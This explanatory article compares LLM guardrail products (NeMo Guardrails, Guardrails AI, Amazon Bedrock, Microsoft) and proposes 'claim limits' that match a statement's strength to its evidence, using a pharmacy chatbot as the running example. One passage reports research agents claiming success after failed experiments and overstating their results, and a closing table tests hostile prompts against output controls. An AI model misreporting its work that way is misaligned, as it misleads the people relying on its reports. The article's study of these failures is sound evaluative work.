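Guardrails AI has three validators that check whether the source supports each sentence in an answer. All three split the source into overlapping chunks, find the chunks closest in meaning to the sentence, and check the sentence against those chunks alone. They differ in how they do this final check.

Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* describes the crudest of them. It converts the sentence and the chunk into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, that represent their meaning, and calculates the cosine distance

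$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, which roughly means that the texts are unrelated. The sentence passes if the distance is below a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. The default is 0.8, which accepts almost anything on the same subject, while the sample code uses 0.2.

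Closeness in meaning is a poor test of support. Bespoke Labs' *Integrations* gives an example for a different validator: "Alex likes cats" should pass if the source is "Alex likes cats and dogs" and fail if it is "Alex likes dogs, but not cats". Both sources have the same subject and nearly the same words, so a distance measure would probably not separate them well. Similarly, the pharmacy's draft would be close to the study, but so would the claim that the supplement does not make adults sleep longer.

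The second validator passes the sentence and the chunk to a model trained to recognise entailment. Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* lists a default minimum confidence of 0.3, so a sentence can pass even when the model scores it as more likely unsupported than supported. The third validator, `ProvenanceLLM`, prompts a language model for a yes-or-no answer on each sentence, so it doesn't need a confidence threshold.

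The sample code in Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM* tests the sentence "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun" against three facts about the sun. A comment in the code describes the sentence as not false but still unsupported. The sentence is in fact false, since Pluto is no longer classified as a planet, but a grounding check can also fail a true sentence if its source doesn't mention it.

Splitting the source into chunks is a particular problem for research papers. By default, a chunk is five sentences long, and the entailment validator checks the draft against only the closest one. For the draft about the supplement, this would probably be the passage in the results that reports the 20 minutes. The study's main weakness is how it chose its participants, and if that is described several pages earlier, under "Methods", the validator would miss it. `ProvenanceLLM` uses three chunks by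 default, which helps only if the passage about participants is among them. The pharmacy chain would do better to check against the whole abstract, where a paper usually states its design next to its result.

### What a score of 0.8 means

The same number has different meanings in these products.

| Check | What 0.8 would mean |
|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, self-check | It can't occur, since the score is either 0 or 1 |
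| Amazon Bedrock, grounding score | The checker rates the response as fairly well grounded |
| Provenance NLI | The entailment model is fairly confident |
| Google and Cloud APIM | The source supports about four claims in five |
| Provenance Embeddings | The sentence and the source have little in common |

A threshold that works in one product is therefore meaningless in another, and it may not carry over between versions of the same check. AWS warns that the two versions of its check can score the same response differently, and advises developers to retest their thresholds when they switch.

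When the score expresses confidence, 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that the source supports the answer. If the checker is well calibrated, the source supports about 80 of every 100 answers that score 0.8. Calibration can be poor, and a developer has to label a sample of answers by hand to measure it.

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how well the source text supports the answer, not how good the evidence is. Suppose the pharmacy agent's search had returned the manufacturer's leaflet instead of the study, and the leaflet said "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." The draft would repeat its source word for word and score close to 1. With the study as its source, the same draft should score lower, although a study of 40 people is better evidence than an advertisement. If the search returned both texts, the draft would probably pass in Bedrock, because Bedrock combines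 all the sources it receives and evaluates them together.

The number of participants doesn't affect the score either, so a sentence that accurately reports a study of 40 people should score the same as one that accurately reports a trial of 4,000.

### A strict and a lenient checker

Bedrock offers a stricter and a more lenient version of its check. The stricter version, Classic, is the default. It lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The more lenient version, Standard, accepts responses that include reasoning. Suppose the pharmacy chain tries a strict checker and a lenient one like these, and runs each in two ways, as a yes-or-no question and as a score with a threshold of 0.7. The scores in the table are invented.

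| Answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." | No, 0.35 | Yes, 0.85 |
| "This supplement may help adults sleep longer." | No, 0.60 | Yes, 0.90 |
| "In one study of 40 adults, people who took this supplement reported sleeping 20 minutes longer than people who didn't." | Yes, 0.95 | Yes, 0.97 |
| The same sentence, followed by "Check for interactions before you recommend it." | No, 0.55 | Yes, 0.80 |

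The strict checker blocks the draft because the study contains no causal claim about the supplement. To that extent, a strict entailment check already limits how much an answer can claim. The lenient checker lets the draft through because the study is about this supplement and reports longer sleep among adults who took it. Many human readers would also accept the sentence as a fair summary.

A strict checker blocks some reasonable answers, such as those in the second and fourth rows. The second is cautious but still an inference from the study, and the fourth adds sensible advice that isn't in the paper. The pharmacist therefore gets only restatements of the source, and the chain might soon switch to the lenient version to stop the complaints.

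If a checker returns a score, the chain can adjust the threshold to look for a compromise. Lowering the strict checker's threshold to 0.5 would let the second and fourth answers through and still block the draft. Raising the lenient checker's threshold to 0.9 would block the draft too, but also the fourth answer. A yes-or-no check has no threshold to adjust, so the developer can only reword the prompt.

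The chain would also have to check the version setting each time it updates a guardrail. In Bedrock, if a developer's update leaves out the line that selects the Standard version, the guardrail reverts to the Classic version, which gives different scores, while the old thresholds still apply.

Microsoft's groundedness service lets users choose a subject area. Microsoft recommends the "medical" setting for healthcare and scientific texts, where it adjusts the checker's sensitivity to the field's terms. The service also has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that explains which passages lack support and why. That explanation would make a good error message when asking the model to try again. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft also offers a feature that rewrites unsupported passages to match the source documents.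 Microsoft doesn't promise that the result is accurate, since a corrected answer still depends on those documents.

### How often the checkers are right

Vendors' figures for their own checkers deserve some caution. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* puts the company's model at the top of LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for this task, with 77.4 percent and a response time of about 200 milliseconds on one graphics processor. A leaderboard is better evidence than a private test because every checker is tested on the same examples, but the company is reporting its own rank. If the figure is right, the top model still misjudges more than one claim in five. The score isn't directly comparable with NeMo's 80 percent in 2023 because the two tests used different material, so the two figures don't show whether checkers have improved.

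A checker with high overall accuracy can also miss the error that matters most to the pharmacy chain, which is overstating a real finding. Suppose half of a test set consists of unsupported claims, and a tenth of those are overstatements while the rest are invented facts. A checker that misses every overstatement loses only five percentage points of accuracy, so it could still rank first in the table while passing every version of "This supplement makes adults sleep longer."

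The chain would therefore need its own test. It could collect a hundred past answers with their sources, add some deliberate overstatements, and have two pharmacists mark which answers the sources support. Caylent, a consultancy that compared Bedrock's grounding scores with a Claude-based judge for a legal chatbot, also stresses that such a reference standard is important. Without one, a disagreement between two checkers doesn't show which is wrong.

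### Automated reasoning: a solver in place of the judge

Bedrock has another check that compares an answer with a company's written rules, such as a staff handbook, and uses a proof instead of a model to reach the final verdict. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules".

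The company first uploads a document, and language models extract its rules and turn them into logical formulas. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the rule that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave:

$$\text{isFullTime} \wedge (\text{tenureMonths} > 12) \Rightarrow \text{eligibleForParentalLeave}.$$

An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The bot replies that she is eligible. Language models translate this exchange into two premises, $\text{isFullTime} = \text{true}$ and $\text{tenureMonths} = 18$, and one claim, $\text{eligibleForParentalLeave} = \text{true}$. A solver of the same type as Agent-C's Z3 then proves that the claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the result is "valid".

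Now suppose she has been there for only 6 months and the bot still replies that she is eligible. With this rule alone, the service would return "satisfiable" rather than "invalid". People with more than 12 months qualify under the rule, but it doesn't exclude anyone else, so the claim could be true or false. Most readers of the handbook would assume the exclusion, but a solver applies it only if it is written as a separate rule.

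The solver is exact, but AWS acknowledges that the translation isn't. Several models translate each exchange independently, and the service reports the share that agree as a confidence score. If too few agree, it returns "translation ambiguous". Like NeMo's hallucination rail, this method relies on agreement, and it has the same weakness, because the models may all misread a sentence in the same way.

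*Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, defends this division of labour. When a model only translates and a solver decides, the last step remains sound, rather than merely probable as it would be if a model made the final judgement. However, this guarantee covers only the formula, not the English sentence. Sankar and colleagues also mention work on incorrect translations that lead the solver to the same verdict as the correct one. A developer who tests only the verdicts would not notice such an error until a different question exposed it.

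A "valid" result also covers only what the models could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find this valid. The service lists the parts it could not translate. The application has to read that list and act on the result, because the check only reports its findings and never blocks an answer.

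AWS is still working on translating the rules. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools in June that help customers improve a policy with less manual effort, and repeated that the results depend on how well customers have defined the policy.

For the pharmacy chain, the check would suit questions about refunds or staff leave, which a handbook can answer. It would do little for the supplement, because a handbook has no variable for what makes people sleep, so the check would leave the draft's only claim untranslated. Uploading the study wouldn't help much either, because it contains findings but no rules. The chain would have to write a rule about what an agent may say based on an observational study, and would still need a model to determine whether "makes adults sleep longer" breaks it. AWS advises against using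 automated reasoning for subjective decisions that need human judgement, and how strongly to word a finding is often such a decision.

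## Claim strength, and why most frameworks do not limit it

Claim strength is how much a statement asserts. The pharmacy agent's draft, "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", is too strong for one observational study of 40 people. A statement can be too strong because it sounds too certain, covers too many people, states too large an effect, or says that one thing causes another when the evidence only shows that the two occur together.

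### Five versions of one sentence

Each sentence in this table is stronger than the one above it in a single respect.

| Version | What makes it stronger |
|---|---|
| "In one study, adults who took this supplement may have slept longer than those who didn't." | (Weakest version) |
| "In one study, adults who took this supplement slept longer than those who didn't." | Certainty: "may have" is gone |
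| "Adults who take this supplement sleep longer than those who don't." | Generality: all adults, not one group |
| "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." | Cause instead of association |
| "This supplement makes adults sleep at least 20 minutes longer." | Size of the effect |

"Makes adults sleep longer" ranks above "adults who take it sleep longer than those who don't" because it takes more evidence to establish, usually an experiment that assigns people to take the supplement or not. The first claim doesn't logically imply the second. People who buy sleep supplements often sleep badly, so a supplement could lengthen their sleep and they could still sleep less than people who don't take it.

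Some pairs of claims cannot be ranked by overall strength. The word-swapping validator `NoCertainEffect` changed the draft to "This supplement may make adults sleep longer." That sentence is less certain than "Adults who take this supplement sleep longer than those who don't," but it is about a cause, while the other is only about an association.

To put this formally, give each claim $c$ a grade on each of the four lines, $c_1$ to $c_4$. Then

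$$c \leq c' \quad\text{if}\quad c_i \leq c'_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

If each line had only two grades, there would be 16 kinds of claim and 120 pairs of them. In 55 of those pairs, nearly half, each claim would be stronger than the other on some line, so neither would rank higher overall. A developer could force a ranking by adding up the grades, but would then have to decide how many grades of certainty equal one grade of causation.

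*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for scientific claims. It writes a claim as $\text{Claim}(h, s, b, m)$, where $h$ is the hypothesis, including whether the relationship is causal or an association, $s$ is the strength, $b$ is the boundary within which the claim applies, and $m$ is its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Claims are ranked as stronger or weaker relative to a field of research, and the parts need not share a single scale. A claim can therefore be weakened by changing its hypothesis or boundary, as well as by adding "may". For example, a claim about a causal mechanism might become one about a predictive association, and a claim about treating patients might become one about certain cell lines.

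The scheme also covers what a text implies. If the pharmacy agent e-mailed its most cautious sentence to forty branches under the heading "What to recommend for poor sleep", the e-mail as a whole would imply a much stronger claim than the sentence alone.

### A claim limit

A claim limit is a rule that determines, from the evidence, how strong a statement may be. Let $E$ be an evidence record, which is structured data on what supports a claim, and let $D$ be the field. The limit is a set $L(E, D)$ of permitted claims, and a draft $c$ passes if

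$$c \in L(E, D).$$

The set should also satisfy one condition. If it contains a claim, it should contain every weaker version of that claim:

$$c \in L(E,D) \ \text{ and } \ c' \leq c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c' \in L(E,D).$$

For the pharmacy, the record would describe paper P0417 as an observational study of 40 adults with self-reported sleep and a difference of 20 minutes. The chain might permit only the weakest version in the table, because people are poor judges of how long they slept. A field that relies on questionnaires might also accept "slept longer". If the record instead described a randomised trial that measured 4,000 adults' sleep with instruments, both fields might permit "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." Whether a sentence passes therefore depends on both $E$ and $D$.

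Some claims can't be ranked against each other by strength, so a limit can have several strongest permitted claims. A limit also sets only a maximum strength, so an agent would pass if it said a thoroughly tested vaccine "may have helped some people in one study", even though that is badly misleading.

A claim limit checks whether the agent has strong enough evidence for a statement, not whether the statement is true. It rejects the draft about the supplement because the agent has no good evidence for it, even though the supplement may work. It can also permit a claim based on a large trial that turns out to be false because the trial's result was a fluke.

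A claim limit also does not test grounding. It would reject the draft even if the agent had copied it word for word from the manufacturer's leaflet, because the leaflet is an advertisement and therefore weak evidence.

A model trained on thousands of supplement advertisements could be highly confident that the supplement works, but that confidence would not justify permitting a stronger claim.

### What the built-in rules cover

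None of the built-in rules that NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and AgentSpec describe grades the strength of a claim by the evidence for it.

NVIDIA's catalogue for NeMo Guardrails had eight categories in June 2026: content safety, jailbreak protection, topic control, personal data, agent security, fact-checking and hallucination, self-checks, and services from other companies. Fact-checking comes closest to limiting claim strength, but the prompt in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* has no field for the type of study or the number of participants. A capable judge model might notice these details if they appear in the source, but the prompt has no instruction to look for them.

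As of autumn 2026, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 validators. At least a dozen check formatting, such as whether an output is exactly two words long. Four come fairly close to limiting claim strength: the three provenance validators and Wiki Provenance, which compares an output with Wikipedia.

Two other validators could help in some cases. Logic Check looks for logical fallacies, so it might flag "Users slept longer, so the supplement works." The draft contains only the conclusion, so there is no faulty argument to find. LLM Critic has a model grade a response against criteria the developer supplies, which could include one about overstatement. The pharmacy chain would have to write that criterion and give the grading model the facts about the study. The Hub also has a validator that rejects any text containing the name of a drug. It would block many overstatements about medicines,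 but also most of the answers a pharmacist needs.

Nearly all the predicates that Wang and colleagues published for AgentSpec in 2025 concern an action or its surroundings, such as whether an object a robot is about to throw is fragile. The predicate about sensitive information checks the content of a message, but not whether its claims are well supported.

The Hub describes each validator in only a sentence or two, so a validator might do more than its description suggests. But a validator that graded claims by study design would need information about the study, and its description would probably mention this.

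### How often models broaden a finding

A missing rule would matter little if models seldom overstated. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models on exactly the pharmacy agent's task, summarising a study. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original abstracts or articles, most of them from leading science and medical journals, and looked for three changes:

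- A statement about the people in the study becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The past tense becomes the present, so that "was associated with" turns into "is associated with".
- A finding becomes advice, as when a summary recommends a diet that the original only reported on.

A text counted as "generalised" if its conclusions had at least one of these features. The table shows what percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, were generalised. One prompt only asked for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

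| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an effect like that of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A developer shouldn't assume that putting "do not overstate what the research shows" in a system prompt will work. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76 percent compared with 0.7.

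Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this work. The recommendation seems a little generous for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its summaries were generalised twice as often as the abstracts. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

People overstate too, so the researchers also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries. They used 100 medical articles that specialists had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

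These counts exaggerate the harm somewhat. A summary that changes "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as broader, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that general statements are often justified, and they compared summaries with the original text without judging whether its conclusions had enough support. The models they tested are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones.

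The study may also undercount because it has no category for turning an association into a cause. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is more serious and is the same mistake as in the pharmacy's draft.

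*Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such general statements. It offers a possible reason for the results, which is that models may find these statements more credible than people do. If so, a guardrail that uses a model as a judge would tend to approve the same sentences that the writing model produces too readily.

Agents that do research themselves have a similar problem. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, reports that agents claimed success after experiments that had clearly failed. When writing up the work, Claude Code called it "the first ever paper" in its area, regardless of the results. Four attempts are too few to show how common this is. The paper suggests this happens because training rewards models for being agreeable. Peters and Chin-Yee make a similar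 guess, but neither work tests it.

### Hedging words as a signal

Readers might be able to correct for overstatement if a model's hedges were informative. For instance, if "probably" always meant about 70 percent, the pharmacist could learn to read it that way.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a pattern in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They did not require a model to use a word as people do. It could use "perhaps" for things it was sure of, as long as it did so consistently. To measure confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and had a judge count how many contradicted it:

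$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{\text{number of extra answers}}.$$

They then averaged this over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. Within one set of questions, the average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they applied the average from one set to another, the error rose for every model, from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. A reader who had learned what GPT-5's hedges meant in one subject would therefore often be wrong in another.

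Most models seemed to keep their hedges in roughly the same order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small model. So an unhedged sentence from these models tends to indicate more confidence than a hedged one, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less informative.

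Readers attach different probabilities to the same hedging word. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. Its system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, looks up hedges that fit the corrected value, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. On three sets of questions with known answers, the rewriting improved the match between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58 percent. Language models rather than people rated how confident each hedge in the system's word list sounds, so the spread may not match that of real readers.

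Such a system would be useful for many questions, but it wouldn't set a claim limit. Suppose the pharmacy agent were right about supplements nine times in ten, perhaps because it had learned from a lot of medical literature. "This supplement very likely makes adults sleep longer" would then be well calibrated, but the agent's only evidence would still be 40 people's reports. The correction also needs past answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and nobody knows the right answer for a supplement with a single small study.

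### Why the rule is missing

The documentation for the three frameworks gives no reason for omitting a limit on claim strength, so every explanation is partly inference, though some have much better support than others.

The most direct explanation for why most frameworks don't limit claim strength is that their checks receive text but no record of the evidence. The documentation confirms this for NeMo's fact-checking rail and for Guardrails AI's provenance validators. A check can't apply a rule about observational studies if nothing identifies the study as observational. This explains what current checks can do, but not why nobody added an evidence record, since developers can pass other data to a check.

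The pass-or-fail form of most verdicts also explains very little about why most frameworks do not limit claim strength. Strength comes in degrees, but a limit on it is a yes-or-no test, because a draft is either in $L(E,D)$ or not. The degrees matter inside the check, where software has to grade the sentence, and in the error message, which should identify whether the problem is the word "makes" or the missing "may". Guardrails AI's error messages can already hold that information.

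Differences between fields better explain why most frameworks do not limit claim strength. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that the ordering of claims by strength depends on the field, and its reasoning is sound. A company that sells to pharmacies, banks and game studios can ship the same filter for credit-card numbers to all of them, but not the same rule for how strong a claim 40 observations can support. It is an inference that this put vendors off, and they could have shipped an empty template for each customer to fill in, much as they do with topic rules.

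Labelled examples, which a vendor needs to train or test a checker, are also hard to find. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a benchmark for hallucination checkers, sorts 693 samples into seven types of error. These cover wrong or invented entities, relations and circumstances, and words such as "it" that refer to the wrong thing. Some samples with a wrong relation may turn an association into a cause, but the benchmark has no label for excessive certainty or generality. The company's own ProvenanceLLM ranks first, but its score does not separately measure how well it would catch the pharmacy's draft.

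The dataset behind *RIGOURATE*, a system for detecting exaggeration in research papers, shows how much work such labels take. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models located the evidence for each claim elsewhere in the paper and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the paper's peer reviews. Two researchers with PhD-level training then rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is decent, but the sample is small and comes from one field. James and colleagues warn that the system may need changes to work in other fields, and a pharmacy would certainly need its own examples.

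Their results suggest that the shortage isn't permanent. Before training on this data, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, had an agreement of 0.32 with the reference scores, where 1 is perfect. After training it reached 0.58, while the best larger model tested without this training reached 0.49. The reference scores came from models, though, so the small model may partly have learned to imitate how those models score.

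Commercial priorities probably matter more than any of this. NVIDIA writes that its catalogue covers the "most common safety and security concerns". Guardrails AI says its library has two main functions, detecting risks and producing structured data, and lists unsafe code, hallucinations, regulatory violations, toxicity and damage to a company's reputation among the risks. These pages document only what vendors offer, but it is safe to infer that they offer it because customers ask for it first. A leaked credit-card number causes an immediate and obvious loss, whereas an overstated sentence about sleep may never lead to a complaint.

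A last explanation is that a stricter check blocks more good answers. AgentSpec's rules stopped the household robot from completing some safe tasks, and strict grounding checks reject sensible advice. In Peters and Chin-Yee's main sample, 108 of the 200 journal abstracts had a generalised conclusion. A crude rule against general statements, the present tense and advice would therefore have rejected 54 percent of the abstracts, all of which editors had accepted. Some of those abstracts may deserve rejection, but a company whose guardrail blocked half its answers would switch it off. A limit that took the evidence into account would block fewer, but nobody has measured how many for a product like the pharmacy agent.

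### Does strict entailment already do the job?

A strict entailment check already rejects the pharmacy's draft, so a separate limit may seem unnecessary.

This is right as long as the source does not overstate its own evidence. Suppose the abstract of P0417 ended with "We conclude that this supplement lengthens sleep in adults." The draft would follow from the abstract, so even the strictest check would pass it. Authors have the most reason to promote their findings in the abstract, so James and colleagues treat abstracts as a source of claims to test and look for the evidence in the body of the paper.

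The researchers also tested whether their system responds to wording alone, by writing several versions of one claim from a paper about how language models represent sentences and leaving the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. One that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and two others scored 0.2 and 0.6. A yes-or-no entailment check would have to set a cutoff somewhere in this range. This is only an illustration, since the researchers wrote the versions themselves and used a single paper.

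An entailment check can also be too strict. A report of a large randomised trial might state only that the group taking the supplement slept 20 minutes longer than the placebo group. Strictly, this doesn't entail that the supplement makes adults in general sleep longer, because the trial included only some adults. Most researchers would still accept that conclusion from a large, well-run trial, and a claim limit could permit it. An entailment check can therefore block a reasonable inference that a claim limit would allow, as well as let through a copied exaggeration that the limit would catch.

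### Could a developer add the rule?

All three frameworks accept a developer's own code, as Python actions in NVIDIA's library, predicates in AgentSpec and validators in Guardrails AI. The metadata that Guardrails AI passes with each call can hold the data for several validators at once, so an evidence record could travel next to the source texts. In simplified Python, the pharmacy's validator could look like this:

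```python
class WithinClaimLimit(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        record = metadata["evidence_record"]
        claim = grade_claim(value)
        limit = permitted_claims(record, field="sleep")
        if claim in limit:
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(error_message=limit.explain(claim))
```

So these frameworks can limit claims, but most of the work is in providing the three things this code assumes, and none of the frameworks supplies them.

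The first line of the function needs an evidence record, so a person or program has to read P0417 and enter "observational", "40 adults" and "self-reported". If the pharmacy agent fills in its own record, it can misread the study there as it did in the draft, and a record that wrongly contains "randomised trial" would allow the sentence the chain is meant to block. A librarian could enter the details by hand for a few hundred papers, but not for every paper a search might return.

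`grade_claim` has to determine how certain, general, large and causal a sentence's claim is. A word list isn't enough, as we saw when the reask replaced "makes adults sleep longer" with "With this supplement, adults sleep longer", so the function would almost certainly call a model. If the model graded each of the four properties correctly 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right for only 66 percent of sentences. Not every mistake would change the verdict, but whoever builds the chain would have to measure how many do.

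`permitted_claims` sets the limit. Once a sentence has its grades, ordinary code can check them exactly against a finite table in microseconds. A programmer could write that code in an afternoon, but filling in the table would take much longer, because the chain's pharmacists would first have to agree on what they can tell a customer on the basis of one observational study, and whether a second such study would change that.

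## Systems that tie claims to evidence

A claim limit needs an evidence record, a way to grade what a sentence claims, and a table of the claims each kind of evidence permits. Several works from 2026, some theoretical and some working software, offer parts of this. Most cover subjects other than answers about research, such as sensor readings, company reports or audits of agents. Together they contain enough ideas to build a small claim limit for the pharmacy chain.

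### From evidence to the strongest permitted claim

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* is a work of theory. In its terms, evidence $E$ licenses a claim $c$ when the support that the evidence provides covers the support that the claim requires:

$$E \text{ licenses } c \iff \text{Sup}(E,c) \succeq \text{Req}(c).$$

Both sides are profiles, not single scores. Each profile includes how directly the test bears on the claim, whether the design can identify a cause, how large the effect is, and whether others can reproduce the result. If a field requires a design that can identify a cause before anyone writes "makes", a study without such a design would not qualify by finding an effect of two hours instead of 20 minutes.

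The paper then defines an operation that turns a raw claim into one that the evidence licenses. It takes all the weaker versions of the claim, keeps the licensed ones, and returns the strongest of those. In the notation of the previous section,

$$\text{Cal}(c, E) = \text{the strongest members of } \{c' : c' \leq c\} \cap L(E, D).$$

If the evidence supports nothing, this operation leaves only a statement that the claim is still a proposal. It rejects the pharmacy's draft and supplies a replacement that is no more cautious than the evidence requires, whereas a claim limit alone would only reject the draft.

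One of the paper's examples is Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating biomedical hypotheses. It suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked against particular tumour cell lines in laboratory tests. Those results support a claim about those cell lines, but the claim "Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments" would need evidence from patients.

The paper simulates seven kinds of AI research system, run 128 times with random variation, but reports no experiment with real systems. Overclaiming disappears in the simulation under "perfect calibration" because that setting, by definition, forces every claim to stay within its limit. The author chose all the parameters and presents the simulation only as an illustration.

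### Claims that more data cannot settle

Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledization*, add a test of whether the observations could distinguish a world in which the claim is true from one in which it is false. Let $P(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities of all possible observations if the world is in state $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the truth value of the claim in that state. The claim is admissible if

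$$P(\cdot \mid x) = P(\cdot \mid x') \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The pharmacy's draft fails this test. Suppose that in one world the supplement adds 20 minutes of sleep. In another it does nothing, but the people who buy it go to bed 20 minutes earlier than everyone else. Any given result from a survey comparing users with non-users is equally likely in both worlds, so the survey can't establish whether "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", which is true only in the first. These two worlds give no reason to reject the claim "Users report longer sleep than non-users", since it is true in both.

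Surveying 4,000 people instead of 40 would estimate the difference more precisely, but it would not show whether the supplement caused it. A randomised trial would, because chance would decide who takes the supplement. A claim limit therefore has to depend on a study's design as well as its size.

Under this scheme, the software certifies an admissible claim if the actual observations support it strongly enough. It rejects a claim if it can show that the observations could not settle the claim, and it leaves all other claims unresolved.

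Jiao and colleagues built a prototype for sensor data and tested it mainly on data they had generated, with known right answers. When they twice reduced what the sensors could measure, the number of admissible kinds of claim fell from 12 to 6, then to 3. It returned to 12 when they restored the sensors. Adding noise without changing what the sensors measured left the number unchanged.

In another test, the researchers constructed 7,500 cases in which the sensors could not settle the claim. In 1,331 of them (17.7 percent), the observations still appeared to support the claim strongly enough to pass the threshold. The prototype rejected all 7,500. The researchers chose these cases to demonstrate the problem, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often it occurs in practice.

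The prototype did much worse outside this controlled setting. In 40 simulated houses it certified nothing, partly because it rarely matched a claim to the right object. The researchers also tried a simpler rule on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The rule accepted a claim about a nearby object only if complete laser-scanner data were available. Of the claims selected this way, 98.2 percent were wrong, compared with 97.1 percent when the researchers selected the same number by the model's confidence alone. (Both figures are so high because the pool included a great many poor detections.)

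The rule failed because it checked whether scanner data existed, not whether the data related to the claim. The citation field in the pharmacy's schema has the same weakness. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their approach works end to end on real data.

### Approving statements before the model writes

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes and tests a system that answers questions about 25 listed companies in five Korean corporate groups. Before the model writes an answer, the system limits what the model may use. Only statements that have passed a series of source checks, which the paper calls promotion, may enter an answer as facts.

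The software first registers a source document and its permitted uses. It then extracts the text, stores a digital fingerprint of the file with the location of the evidence, and produces candidate statements. A candidate is promoted for use once it has a link to its source and labels for the company and the type of claim. This build contains 113 promoted statements. One gives Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue as 300.9 trillion won and its operating income as 32.7 trillion won.

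When a question comes in, code selects a few promoted statements and a model turns them into an answer. If the answer fails its checks, the software puts the same statements into a template without using a model. The pharmacy chain could do the same with its papers. Someone would promote one careful statement about P0417, so the agent would no longer have to interpret the study.

Ahn and Kim first ran 30 fixed questions, and all 109 expected references led to a promoted statement. They then damaged a valid case in seven ways, and the checks caught all seven. In 270 runs, with three models and three runs per question, no internal data or investment recommendations reached the reader. However, 72 runs failed a check on the part the model wrote, for example because it lacked the required structure or a reference to a selected statement. GPT-4.1 mini passed every check in 86 percent of its runs,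 Claude Sonnet 4 in 69 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66 percent.

Another experiment compared three ways of enforcing the same rules on Claude Sonnet 4, with 120 runs each. In 30 of the runs, the prompt was meant to elicit a recommendation or internal data.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused, of 90 | Hostile prompts refused, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
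| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate output filter | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Checks with a template as fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 |

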